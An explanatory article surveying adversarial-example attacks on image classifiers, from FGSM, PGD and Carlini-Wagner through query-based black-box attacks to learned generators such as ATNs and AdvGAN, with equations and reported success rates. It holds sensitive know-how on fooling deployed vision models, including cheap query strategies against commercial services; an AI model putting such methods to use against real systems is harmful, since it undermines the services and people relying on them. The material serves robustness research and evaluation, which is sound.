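# Adversarial attacks that learn a map from clean to adversarial inputs instead of optimising each input

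## Adversarial examples and the two ways of producing them

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. The input may be text or sound, but most of the research concerns photographs and image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the day, had classified correctly, and altered them in ways that are hard to see. AlexNet then classified every altered picture printed in the paper as an ostrich. The researchers found each alteration by solving an optimisation problem for that one photograph, and most attacks since then have worked the same way. From 2017 on, other researchers instead trained a neural network once and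 then used it to convert any photograph into an adversarial one.

The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They moved every pixel value in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007 on the scale that the classifier GoogLeNet uses internally, which is roughly the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look identical to a person, but the classifier's answer went from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018).

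The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines an adversarial example by three conditions. The altered input x′ must lie within a set distance of the original x; both must belong to the same true class; and the classifier must be right about x and wrong about x′. A clean input is an unaltered input that the model classifies correctly. The second condition excludes changes to the true class, such as painting a gibbon over the panda. Experimenters seldom check this condition for each image. They assume that a small change preserves the true class, as *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) states explicitly.

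Definitions differ on the third condition. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, prefers to count every input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not the mistake happens, because otherwise the "error rate on adversarial examples" would always be 100%. The narrower definition, under which an altered input that the model still gets right is a failed attempt, is more convenient for comparing attacks.

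### Budgets, goals and access

The perturbation is the difference between x′ and x. The largest perturbation allowed is called the perturbation budget, ε, and a success rate means very little without it. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), describes the two common ways of measuring the perturbation. The ℓ∞ norm limits the change to each pixel separately, and the ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean distance between the two images. Most image attacks use the per-pixel limit, typically 8 or 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), which tests attacks on medical-imaging models, uses five budgets from 2, which is nearly imperceptible, to 32, which is clearly visible.

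Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy use a linear model to explain why such small changes are enough. The model multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the total by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so individually invisible shifts can add up to a large change in the output. The three researchers argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. The direction of the shifts matters because random ones mostly cancel out. Szegedy and colleagues compared random and computed perturbations on handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in two small networks, while perturbations of about 0.06, computed for each network, made that network misclassify every digit. An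 attacker therefore has to search for adversarial examples or learn where they lie.

An untargeted attack on a photograph of a dog succeeds if the model gives any answer other than "dog", while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a specific wrong answer that the attacker chose in advance, such as "airplane". Targeted attacks are usually much harder. The benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) allows 10 search steps per picture for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones.

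How an attacker can search for adversarial examples depends on their access to the target model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), distinguishes several levels of access in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel to increase the model's error fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights. If the model returns a confidence score for each class, the attacker can still estimate the gradient by making small changes and watching how the scores move. A hard-label query returns only the model's final answer, so the attacker has no scores to compare. The answer stays "panda" until a change flips it, and most attempts give no hint of whether they came close. Many commercial services allow only hard-label queries, and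 they can notice a customer who sends thousands of nearly identical pictures.

An attacker can avoid most queries to the target by computing adversarial examples on a surrogate model, which the attacker fully controls, and then sending them to the target. Examples that also fool the target are said to transfer. Szegedy and colleagues observed this in 2013. A network with two layers of 100 units misclassified 20.3% of the digits they had perturbed to fool a network with two layers of 200 units. When they perturbed digits to fool the smaller network, the larger one misclassified 6.6%.

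The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of tested inputs on which the attack makes the target model err. This rate depends strongly on the target. In a benchmark with 1,000 pictures and a budget of 16, Wang and colleagues ran a basic iterative attack on a surrogate, ResNet-50. The attack succeeded on 99.6% of the pictures against ResNet-50 itself, 36.5% against VGG-16, another convolutional network, and 7.5% against a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture.

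An attacker can run a randomised attack several times on the same picture. Best-of-N success counts the attack as successful if any of N attempts works. If each attempt independently had a 30% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed in 97% of cases. Attempts on the same picture are seldom independent, so the real gain is smaller, but best-of-ten and single-attempt success rates are still not comparable.

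### One search per input, or one map for all

Both ways of producing adversarial examples rest on a loss L(f(x), y), a number that is high when the classifier f gives little probability to the true class y. Ordinary training holds the inputs fixed and adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss. An attack, as Mądry and colleagues put it, holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise it. The traditional formulation is this:

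For each clean input x, find the x′ that maximises L(f(x′), y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The solution is one picture, and for the next picture the attacker starts again. This is per-example optimisation. The alternative is a single problem, which the attacker solves before the attack begins:

An attack that learns a map g from clean to adversarial inputs chooses the map's parameters θ to maximise the average of L(f(g(x)), y) over clean inputs x, subject to ‖g(x) − x‖∞ ≤ ε for every x.

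Here the attacker optimises the weights of a neural network, called a generator, that implements the learned map g. To attack a new picture, the attacker passes it through g and clips any pixel that exceeds the budget. The classifier f is needed only during training, when a surrogate can replace the target.

The second formulation has a general theory outside the study of attacks. In *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, Amos (2022) treats it as a way of using one training run to share computation across many similar optimisation problems. For any x, g(x) is one of the candidates in the first problem, so no map can have a higher average loss than a perfect search on each input. The amortisation gap is the amount by which the map's outputs fall short of the best solutions found separately for each input.

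Real searches are imperfect, however, and Amos notes that a learned model may do well where a gradient-based search does badly, because it can use what other instances of the problem have in common. Amos also remarks that maps that produce a solution without evaluating the objective again tend to work best when the solution has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. This is less encouraging for attacks on images, since a perturbation of a 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 dimensions.

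There are also two ways to train the map g. The attacker can pass g's outputs through a model whose gradients are available and train g to raise that model's loss, or can collect adversarial examples from a per-example attack and train g to reproduce them. The second method needs no gradients from the model while g is being trained, but Amos warns that it can fail when a problem has many solutions. A panda photograph has many adversarial versions, and the average of two that fool the model may well not fool it. One remedy is to have g learn a probability distribution over the solutions and sample from it, instead of producing a single compromise.

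### Clean and adversarial distributions

The clean distribution P(x) gives the probability that each possible picture turns up as a clean input. Nobody can write it down, but anyone can sample from it by picking a photograph from a suitable collection. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, points out that every attack procedure defines a second distribution, which he calls p_adv. Running the attack on a picture and its true label, both drawn from the clean distribution, produces an altered picture that is one sample from p_adv. Repeating this many times samples the whole distribution, even though no formula for it exists. The attack's search is only approximate and often has random steps, so the same photograph can lead to different results on different runs.

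On Goodfellow's account, the distribution of adversarial examples, P(x′), depends on the procedure that produces them, so changing the attack, the target model or the budget also changes P(x′). A generator that learns P(x′) from examples therefore learns the characteristics of the attack that supplied them. In *DTA*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) describe their distribution transform-based attack as a transformation from P(x) to P(x′) that replaces optimisation during the attack.

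Some attackers don't need a method that works well on average over clean inputs. Goodfellow considers a classifier with a 2% error rate and an attacker who may submit 10,000 pictures. The attacker submits unaltered pictures until the classifier errs, which takes about 50 on average, and then submits the misclassified picture another 9,950 times. A learned map is useful to an attacker who cannot choose the starting input, such as an intruder who must get past a face-recognition system with his own face, or to one who needs adversarial versions of many given inputs.

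### Four kinds of generative model

A generative model is a model that produces new samples resembling its training data. Learned attacks have borrowed from four main kinds.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of a generator, which turns random noise into samples, and a discriminator, which estimates whether a sample is real or generated. Training alternates between making the discriminator better at distinguishing the two and making the generator's samples harder to distinguish from real ones. An attacker can feed the generator a clean picture and also train it to increase the loss of the model under attack. Producing a sample takes one pass through the generator, but the network doesn't give the sample's probability. "Adversarial" in the name refers to the contest between the two networks, not to adversarial examples.

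A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a picture into a probability distribution over short lists of numbers, and a decoder, which turns such a list back into a picture. Training makes the reconstructions accurate and keeps the lists close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, so that a randomly drawn list decodes into a plausible new picture. The encoder is a learned map that replaces a separate search for the best distribution for each picture. When Amos compared the two methods on a batch of 1,024 handwritten digits, the search took 8 seconds to reach the quality that the encoder reached in 0.4 milliseconds. The comparison excludes training time, and the problems were much smaller than an attack on a full-size photograph.

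A normalizing flow is a chain of invertible steps that turns random noise z into a sample s. Because the chain also runs backwards, one can take any s, recover its z and compute its probability density exactly:

p(s) = p(z) · |det ∂z/∂s|

The second factor corrects for stretching. In one dimension, a step that doubles every number spreads the same probability over twice the length, which halves the density. Training adjusts the steps to make the density of the training examples as high as possible. A conditional normalizing flow takes an additional input at its steps. In an attack, this input is the clean picture or features computed from it, and each new draw of noise gives a different altered version of that picture.

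A diffusion model uses a network trained to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to training pictures until nothing recognisable is left. To produce a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and applies the learned reverse process step by step. This usually takes many passes through the network, so an attack built on a diffusion model loses part of the time that a learned map is supposed to save.

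Advocates of generators expect better transfer as well as speed. *NAT* (2025), which proposes its own generator, argues that iterative attacks need heavy computation and transfer poorly to models built differently from the surrogate. The first criticism is correct, since each new image needs its own series of passes through a model. The second is true of the basic iterative attack, which reached only 7.5% against the vision transformer, but not of all per-example optimisation. In the same benchmark, a newer per-example method called OPS, also working from ResNet-50, reached 90.6% against that transformer. It remains to be seen how much learning a generator improves speed, saves queries and extends attacks to unfamiliar inputs and models, and how much strength it sacrifices on each input.

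## 2013 to 2020: solving a separate problem for each input

The first attacks used optimisation because random changes to a picture rarely fool a network, while the network's gradient reliably shows which way to change every value in the picture and takes little computation. A forward pass runs the picture through the network. A backward pass then computes the gradient by working back through the layers from the loss to the pixels, which takes roughly as much computation as another forward pass.

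Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation r that makes the classifier f assign the picture x + r to a chosen wrong class l. The requirement f(x + r) = l is awkward, because the answer flips suddenly and so has no useful gradient. They replaced it with a penalty:

minimise c·|r| + L(f(x + r), l), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

The loss L is now low when the network gives the wrong class l a high probability, and the constant c sets how much weight distance gets. If c is too high, the picture hardly changes and the attack fails. If it is too low, the attack changes the picture more than necessary. The researchers therefore solved the problem for a series of values of c to find the closest picture that the network classified as l. They used L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that estimates how the function curves from recent gradients, and the attack is named after it.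 The attack succeeded on every picture they tried. On AlexNet the average perturbation was 0.0065 on a scale of 0 to 1, which is less than two intensity levels in an 8-bit image.

Each value of c required a new optimisation, with many forward and backward passes. Goodfellow and colleagues give this heavy computation as one reason why early attempts to train networks on adversarial examples had made little progress.

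### A single gradient step

Goodfellow and colleagues removed the search altogether. If the loss were linear in the pixels, its gradient would be the same everywhere, and the best perturbation within a per-pixel budget would follow at once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

This is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. It costs one forward pass and one backward pass per picture.

For example, suppose a classifier takes four pixels as input and computes a score z, the sum of the pixels weighted by (2, −3, 1, −2). The probability of class A is 1/(1 + e^−z). The clean input (0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2) belongs to class A.

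- Forward pass: z = 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.4. The probability of A is 0.60, so the classifier is right, with a loss of 0.51.
- Backward pass: the gradient of the loss is −(1 − 0.60) times the weights, or (−0.80, 1.20, −0.40, 0.80). Its signs are (−, +, −, +).
- Step with ε = 0.1: the new input is (0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3).
- Result: z = 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.4. The probability of A falls to 0.40, the loss rises to 0.91, and the classifier answers B.

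The score fell by 0.8, which is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. No perturbation within the budget can lower it further, because every pixel already contributes as much as it can. Shifting the four pixels by +0.1, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.1 instead leaves the score at 0.4.

Goodfellow and colleagues ran this attack on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. A budget of 0.25, which leaves the digits legible, raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so one step is only an approximation. Under an attack with the same budget, a deeper network that classified all ten digits still got 10.6% of the altered images right.

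The limitation is clearer on photographs. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, ran FGSM against the classifier Inception v3 on 50,000 pictures from ImageNet, the standard labelled collection. A budget of 2 out of 255 halved the classifier's accuracy, but raising the budget to 32 reduced it little further. The gradient at the clean picture is a poor guide to how the classifier behaves that far from it.

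### Many steps

Kurakin and colleagues therefore recomputed the gradient after every small step:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)))

In the basic iterative method, or I-FGSM, Clip returns any pixel that exceeds the budget or leaves the valid range to the nearest allowed value. The method uses a step size α of 1 out of 255, and the number of steps depends on the budget, with 10 steps for a budget of 8 and 20 for a budget of 16. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass.

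Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update but starts from a random point within the budget, and an attacker can restart it from several such points. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several pictures. The runs ended at points far apart but with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better solutions, though they could not rule out isolated better ones.

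In the same experiments, the loss halfway between two of the solutions was lower than at either solution, but still well above that of a random perturbation. If a generator that learns to imitate a search outputs a compromise between several good solutions, it would therefore lose some of their strength, but not all of it.

Mądry and colleagues also trained networks on PGD examples, so that the weights minimise the loss that the attack maximises. One such network correctly classified 87.3% of clean images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With a budget of 8, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Testing only with FGSM would have overestimated its robustness by about ten percentage points. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 93.2% under a single run of 40 steps and 89.3% under the strongest test, which used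 20 restarts of 100 steps, or 2,000 forward and backward passes per digit.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the older aim of finding the smallest perturbation that works, with a better formulation:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ)

Z holds the logits, the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities, and t is the wrong class that the attacker wants. The second term falls as the logit for t rises relative to the highest other logit, and stops falling once the logit for t is larger by κ. To keep the pixels valid without clipping, Carlini and Wagner wrote x′ as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimised w instead. Of the seven objective functions they compared, the worst was cross-entropy, the usual training loss and the one that earlier attacks had favoured. It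 produced perturbations up to three times as large as those from the best function.

The comparison of formulations used 20 values of c for each image and 10,000 steps for each value, or 200,000 forward and backward passes per image. Most of these steps were a precaution, since 1,000 steps usually came within 5% of the best result.

The extra effort allowed Carlini and Wagner's attack to break defensive distillation, a defence that had seemed to work. Defensive distillation retrains a network in a way that drives its logits far apart. The gradient of the usual loss then becomes so small that a computer rounds it to zero, and gradient attacks stall. The defence's inventors had reported that it cut an earlier attack's success rate on handwritten digits from 91% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every picture.

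### Momentum and transfer

A thorough search on one model can produce adversarial examples that fool only that model. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) made adversarial examples on a surrogate model, Inception v3, and tested them on Inception v4. I-FGSM fooled Inception v3 every time and Inception v4 in 22.8% of cases. The cruder FGSM fooled Inception v3 in only 72.3% of cases but Inception v4 in 28.2%. Dong and colleagues compared this to overfitting, because the repeated steps climb to a peak of the loss that exists only in the surrogate.

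Their remedy, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients and follows its sign:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The factor μ determines how quickly old gradients fade, and dividing by the gradient's size gives each step a similar weight. Directions that help throughout the attack accumulate in the running total, while those that help at only one point tend to cancel out. The attack still fooled Inception v3 every time, and its success rate against Inception v4 rose to 48.8%. It needs no more forward or backward passes than I-FGSM, only enough memory to store the running total. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) builds on this method by adapting the size of each update, and reports better transfer for eight attacks of this family.

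### Searching without gradients

For a target that returns scores, *ZOO* (2017) estimates the gradient in the most direct way. It raises one pixel value slightly, lowers it slightly, and compares the two scores. Inception v3 takes pictures with 268,203 values, so one complete gradient requires 536,406 queries, whereas a white-box attacker needs one backward pass. To avoid estimating complete gradients, ZOO updates 128 values at a time and computes the perturbation as a 32-by-32 image, which it then enlarges. An untargeted attack on one ImageNet picture still took about 20 minutes. A deliberately difficult targeted attack, which made the model classify a bagel as a grand piano, took more than four hours.

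Natural evolution strategies, NES, test the whole picture at once. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, add a random noise pattern u to the picture, subtract the same pattern from it, and compare the target class's score F in the two cases. Averaging over n patterns gives an estimate of the gradient, where σ is the strength of the noise:

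ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

The attack then takes ordinary PGD steps with ĝ in place of the real gradient. The estimate is rough, but it doesn't need to be accurate. In *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018), one gradient-sign step fooled the classifier on more than 60% of pictures when only 20% of the signs, chosen at random, were set correctly and the others were set randomly.

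*Prior Convictions* also proves that NES is close to the best possible estimator for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. But attackers do know that gradients at successive steps point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. The paper's attack, Bandits, carries its estimate over from one step to the next and shares it among neighbouring pixels. Later attacks such as *AdvFlow* (2020) go further by starting from a distribution learned on other pictures.

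The table gives the query counts these papers report for Inception v3. Counts for targeted and untargeted attacks are not comparable, and the averages for the untargeted NES and Bandits attacks cover only attempts that succeeded within 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Model returns | Goal | Queries per picture | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | all scores | untargeted | up to about 384,000 | 88.9% |
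| NES | all scores | untargeted | 1,735 (mean) | 77.8% |
| Bandits | all scores | untargeted | 1,117 (mean) | 95.4% |
| NES | all scores | targeted | 11,550 (median) | 99.2% |
| NES | top score only | targeted | 49,624 (median) | 93.6% |
| NES | label only | targeted | 2.7 million (median) | 90% |

The last row shows how much information the scores carry. With only hard-label queries, the NES attack starts from an image of the target class and gradually moves it towards the original image. It replaces the missing score by adding random noise to the current image many times and counting how often the model still returns the target label.

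*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reduces the number of queries. For any direction θ away from the clean picture, let g(θ) be the distance at which the label changes. The best attack is the direction with the smallest g. Measuring g takes tens of queries, because the attacker has to narrow down the point where the label changes. But one query is enough to test whether a slightly different direction is better. The attacker moves the old distance in the new direction and checks the label. If the label is already wrong, the new direction reaches the boundary sooner. Sign-OPT combines many of these yes-or-no answers into an approximate gradient. Earlier hard-label attacks typically needed more than 20,000 queries per picture. Cheng and colleagues report needing five to ten times fewer than the best competing attack, which suggests a few thousand.

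RayS does not estimate gradients. It considers only directions that move every pixel by the same amount, up or down, and searches for better ones by reversing progressively smaller blocks of pixels. *RayS* (Chen, 2020) reports a large reduction in queries. More surprisingly, several recently published defences had lower accuracy under RayS than under PGD, by as much as 28%, even though PGD has full access to the model and RayS uses only the model's predicted labels.

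### AutoAttack and the measurement of robustness

This can happen because an attack may miss an adversarial example that a better search would find. Finding one demonstrates that the model is vulnerable at that input, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the model is robust there. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on a model's true robustness, and stronger attacks lower that limit. Attacks also fail for different reasons. For example, a defence that flattens the gradient stops PGD but has no such effect on a search that doesn't use gradients.

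Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks in succession and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss based on differences between logits. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and the fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches and checks the model's output scores. AutoAttack has no settings to adjust, so developers cannot make a defence look good by tuning the attack badly. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models and found lower accuracy than originally reported for all but one, often by more than ten percentage points.

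The standard version of AutoAttack runs about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 score queries on each picture it fails to make adversarial. Pictures on which the first attack succeeds take far less computation, because AutoAttack doesn't test them again.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences, made AutoAttack its standard test. It also records lower results when someone designs a stronger attack for a particular defence. PGD alone remains common outside such leaderboards, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark attack. AutoAttack is a demanding comparison for a learned map, which produces one output per picture, because AutoAttack makes thousands of attempts.

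### Time, queries and overfitting

Researchers who turned to learned maps had three complaints about per-example optimisation. The most common is the time it takes per input, which matters mainly to someone who needs adversarial examples in bulk, above all for training. It hardly matters for a single picture, and Carlini and Wagner note that none of their attacks takes more than a few minutes. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of PGD for each CIFAR-10 training picture, so each update of the network required about eight forward and backward passes where ordinary training requires one. Training on FGSM examples was faster, but at larger perturbation budgets the resulting networks had no robustness against PGD. A generator needs only a single pass per input, which makes it much faster than AutoAttack and moderately faster than ten steps of I-FGSM. It saves almost no time over FGSM, and could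 even be slower if the generator is bigger than the classifier.

The number of queries is a more serious obstacle, because queries cost money and attract attention. Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial image-moderation service that charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries. At that price, their targeted attack would cost about $28 per picture if the target returned scores and about $6,500 if it returned only labels. The attacker must repeat much of this work for the next picture, although the target has not changed. An attacker can instead train a surrogate once and reuse it. In a test on handwritten digits in *ZOO*, training a surrogate took 6.16 minutes, after which an FGSM attack on it took 0.002 seconds per digit, compared with 1.38 minutes for ZOO. The surrogate was faster overall for five or more digits, but only 40.6% of its untargeted attacks fooled the target, while all of ZOO's did.

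That loss leads to the third complaint, overfitting to the model attacked. Momentum reduces overfitting, as does using a larger margin κ in Carlini and Wagner's objective. Attacking several surrogates at once also helps, but requires a forward and a backward pass through each. Hardened targets remained difficult: when Dong and colleagues attacked a network trained on adversarial examples from several other models, MI-FGSM from Inception v3 succeeded in only 7.8% of cases. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows that the weakness is not inherent in per-example optimisation and that learning a map does not automatically remove it. A generator trained on many pictures is less likely to exploit the peculiarities of any one of them, but if it trains against a single surrogate, it can still learn that surrogate's peculiarities.

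## 2017 to 2020: the first networks trained to produce adversarial examples

The simplest learned map adds the same perturbation v to every picture, so g(x) = x + v and the only parameters are the pixel values of v. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that a single small v can fool a leading classifier on most photographs. An attacker who has v can attack a new photograph by adding v to it, without running a neural network. From 2017 on, researchers replaced v with networks that adapt the perturbation to the picture and, later, to the wrong answer the attacker wants.

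### One perturbation for every picture

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues look for a v that satisfies two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ, and k(x + v) ≠ k(x) for at least a share 1 − δ of natural pictures x.

Here k(x) is the classifier's predicted label for x, and ξ is the perturbation budget. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes. It differs slightly from the attack success rate because it also includes images that the classifier had already misclassified.

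The algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a training set one picture at a time. If adding v changes the classifier's answer, it moves on to the next picture. Otherwise it computes the smallest extra perturbation that moves the altered picture across the decision boundary, adds it to v, and reduces v if it exceeds the budget. It repeats the pass until the fooling rate on the training set is high enough. The attacker still solves many small optimisation problems, but only for the training pictures.

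The researchers used 10,000 training pictures, ten for each ImageNet class, and a budget of 10 out of 255. On 50,000 new pictures, the fooling rate ranged from 77.8% for the classifier VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F. The rates on the training pictures were at most two percentage points higher. With only 500 training pictures, fewer than one per class, the perturbation still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new pictures. The perturbation computed for VGG-19 also fooled five other networks on 53.6% to 73.5% of pictures.

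Surprisingly, one pattern works on very different photographs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recorded GoogLeNet's wrong answers and found that it assigned pictures from most classes to a few dominant labels. They suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible pictures, so a change in the right direction moves almost any picture into one of them. This helps an attacker who will accept any wrong answer, but not one who wants a particular answer or wants to fool the classifier on the pictures the pattern fails on.

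### Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a neural network to produce a different alteration for each picture. They compare their method with the development of artistic style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of a painter such as Van Gogh. The original 2015 method froze a trained network and adjusted the pixels of each photograph by gradient descent. A year later, other researchers trained a second network to approximate the result in one forward pass. An Adversarial Transformation Network (ATN) similarly replaces the gradient descent of an adversarial attack with one forward pass through a trained network.

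An ATN g attacks a frozen classifier f and has one fixed target class t. Its weights θ minimise a sum over the training pictures:

Σₓ [ β · L_X(g(x), x) + L_Y(f(g(x)), r(f(x), t)) ]

L_X is a squared-error distance between the altered picture and the original, and β sets its weight. L_Y compares the classifier's output on the altered picture with the output the attacker wants. The reranking function r constructs this desired output by taking the classifier's probabilities for the clean picture, replacing the probability of class t with α times the highest probability, and rescaling the result to sum to 1.

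Suppose a classifier gives three classes the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the attacker wants it to choose the third. With α = 1.5, the value Baluja and Fischer used, the third probability becomes 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Rescaling then gives 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50, so the third class has the highest probability and the other two keep their order. The simplest alternative is to set the target probability of the third class to 1, but this discards the classifier's relative probabilities for the other classes and would probably require larger changes to the picture. Either way, training needs only the classifier's outputs and gradients, not the true labels.

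Baluja and Fischer built the network in two ways. A perturbation ATN computes a change and adds it to the image. An adversarial autoencoder generates the entire image, and has to learn to reproduce the original as well as fool the classifier.

Baluja and Fischer first trained autoencoders on handwritten digits, with a separate network for each of the ten target digits. For the simplest architecture, the average success rate rose from 69.1% at β = 0.010 to 84.1% at 0.005 and 95.9% at 0.001, but the altered digits became less faithful to the originals as β fell. The loss penalises large changes but sets no perturbation budget, so these rates are not directly comparable with those of FGSM or PGD. Averaging over targets also obscures the difficult cases. When they gave each of 1,000 digits to all ten networks of another architecture, all ten succeeded on only 283.

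The altered digits transferred badly. Networks with an 82.5% success rate against the classifier used in training succeeded only 7.7% to 28.9% of the time against four others. The rate was just 15.7% against a classifier that differed from the original only in its random starting weights. Training on many inputs had not prevented overfitting to the one model attacked. When Baluja and Fischer trained an ATN against three classifiers at once, its success rate against the two not used in training rose to 34.7% and 64.1%, an early sign that the choice of surrogates matters for transfer.

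For ImageNet, Baluja and Fischer attacked Inception ResNet v2 with four target classes (binoculars, soccer ball, volcano and zebra). Each network trained on only 128,000 images, a tenth of the dataset. The three autoencoder architectures succeeded on between 56.6% and 92.1% of 1,000 test images, depending on the architecture and the target. The two perturbation ATNs reached up to 85.6% on the other targets but almost never got an image classified as "volcano" (0.2% and 0.0%), even though Baluja and Fischer had tuned the training settings on that class.

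The perturbation ATNs could also respond to each input, but they learned mostly to ignore it. They added nearly the same pattern to every picture, in one case a ghostly soccer ball in a corner, so their outputs were in effect universal perturbations. The autoencoders adapted their changes to each picture, for example by darkening the lines on a runway into something like zebra stripes, but they also blurred fine detail.

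### AdvGAN

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a discriminator to keep the altered pictures realistic. Their method, AdvGAN, trains a generator G that takes a clean picture x and outputs a perturbation G(x). The altered picture x + G(x) then goes to both the discriminator and the target model. The loss has three parts:

L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

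- L_adv is low when the target model gives the altered picture the class that the attacker wants. Xiao and colleagues use Carlini and Wagner's margin between class scores here.
- L_GAN is the usual GAN loss, with clean pictures as the real samples and altered pictures as the generated ones.
- L_hinge is the average of max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c). It is zero while the perturbation is smaller than c and grows with any excess.

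The full loss gave a success rate of 98.3% on handwritten digits when each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. The rate was 91.1% without the discriminator and 86.2% with a plain distance penalty similar to the one in ATN. An extra term cannot raise the best success rate a generator could in principle reach, because it only adds another objective. The improvement must therefore come from easier training or a better balance among the terms.

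The altered images did look realistic, which was the discriminator's main purpose. Xiao and colleagues altered 100 ImageNet-type photographs within a per-pixel budget of 0.01, and the classifier Inception v3 assigned every one to the wrong class they had chosen. They then asked online workers whether each altered photograph or its original looked more realistic, showing the two side by side. The workers chose the altered one in 49.4% of 500 comparisons, about what guessing would give. However, with such a small budget, a generator trained without a discriminator might have done equally well.

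Training the generator requires gradients from the target model, but using it afterwards does not. Xiao and colleagues call this setting semi-white-box. When the target's gradients are inaccessible, they first use distillation to train a surrogate f that imitates the target b. They send images to b, record the probabilities it returns, and train f to return similar ones. They then train the generator against f.

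If the attacker uses only clean pictures for distillation, the surrogate f may agree with the target b on them but differ on altered ones. Xiao and colleagues therefore alternate between training the generator against the current surrogate and retraining the surrogate on the target's answers to the generator's latest outputs. This dynamic distillation corrects the mistakes in the surrogate that the generator has been exploiting. Compared with using clean pictures alone, it raised the attack's success rate from 10.3% to 78.5% against one CIFAR-10 classifier and from 13.3% to 81.8% against another. Against three digit classifiers, success rates rose from between 30.7% and 87.3% to at least 90.1%.

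In the black-box attack, the generator still trains against a surrogate model and attacks a different target, but the surrogate continues to be trained on the target's outputs for adversarial examples. Xiao and colleagues' claim that the attack does not depend on transfer is therefore true only in a narrow sense. The method as described also needs probabilities from the target, so hard-label queries would not be enough.

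AdvGAN achieved its strongest result in a public competition. In *mnist challenge*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited attacks on a digit classifier they had trained on PGD examples, keeping its weights secret. AdvGAN finished first, reducing the classifier's accuracy to 92.76%. The runner-up, which ran PGD on three independently trained copies of the network, reduced it to 93.54%.

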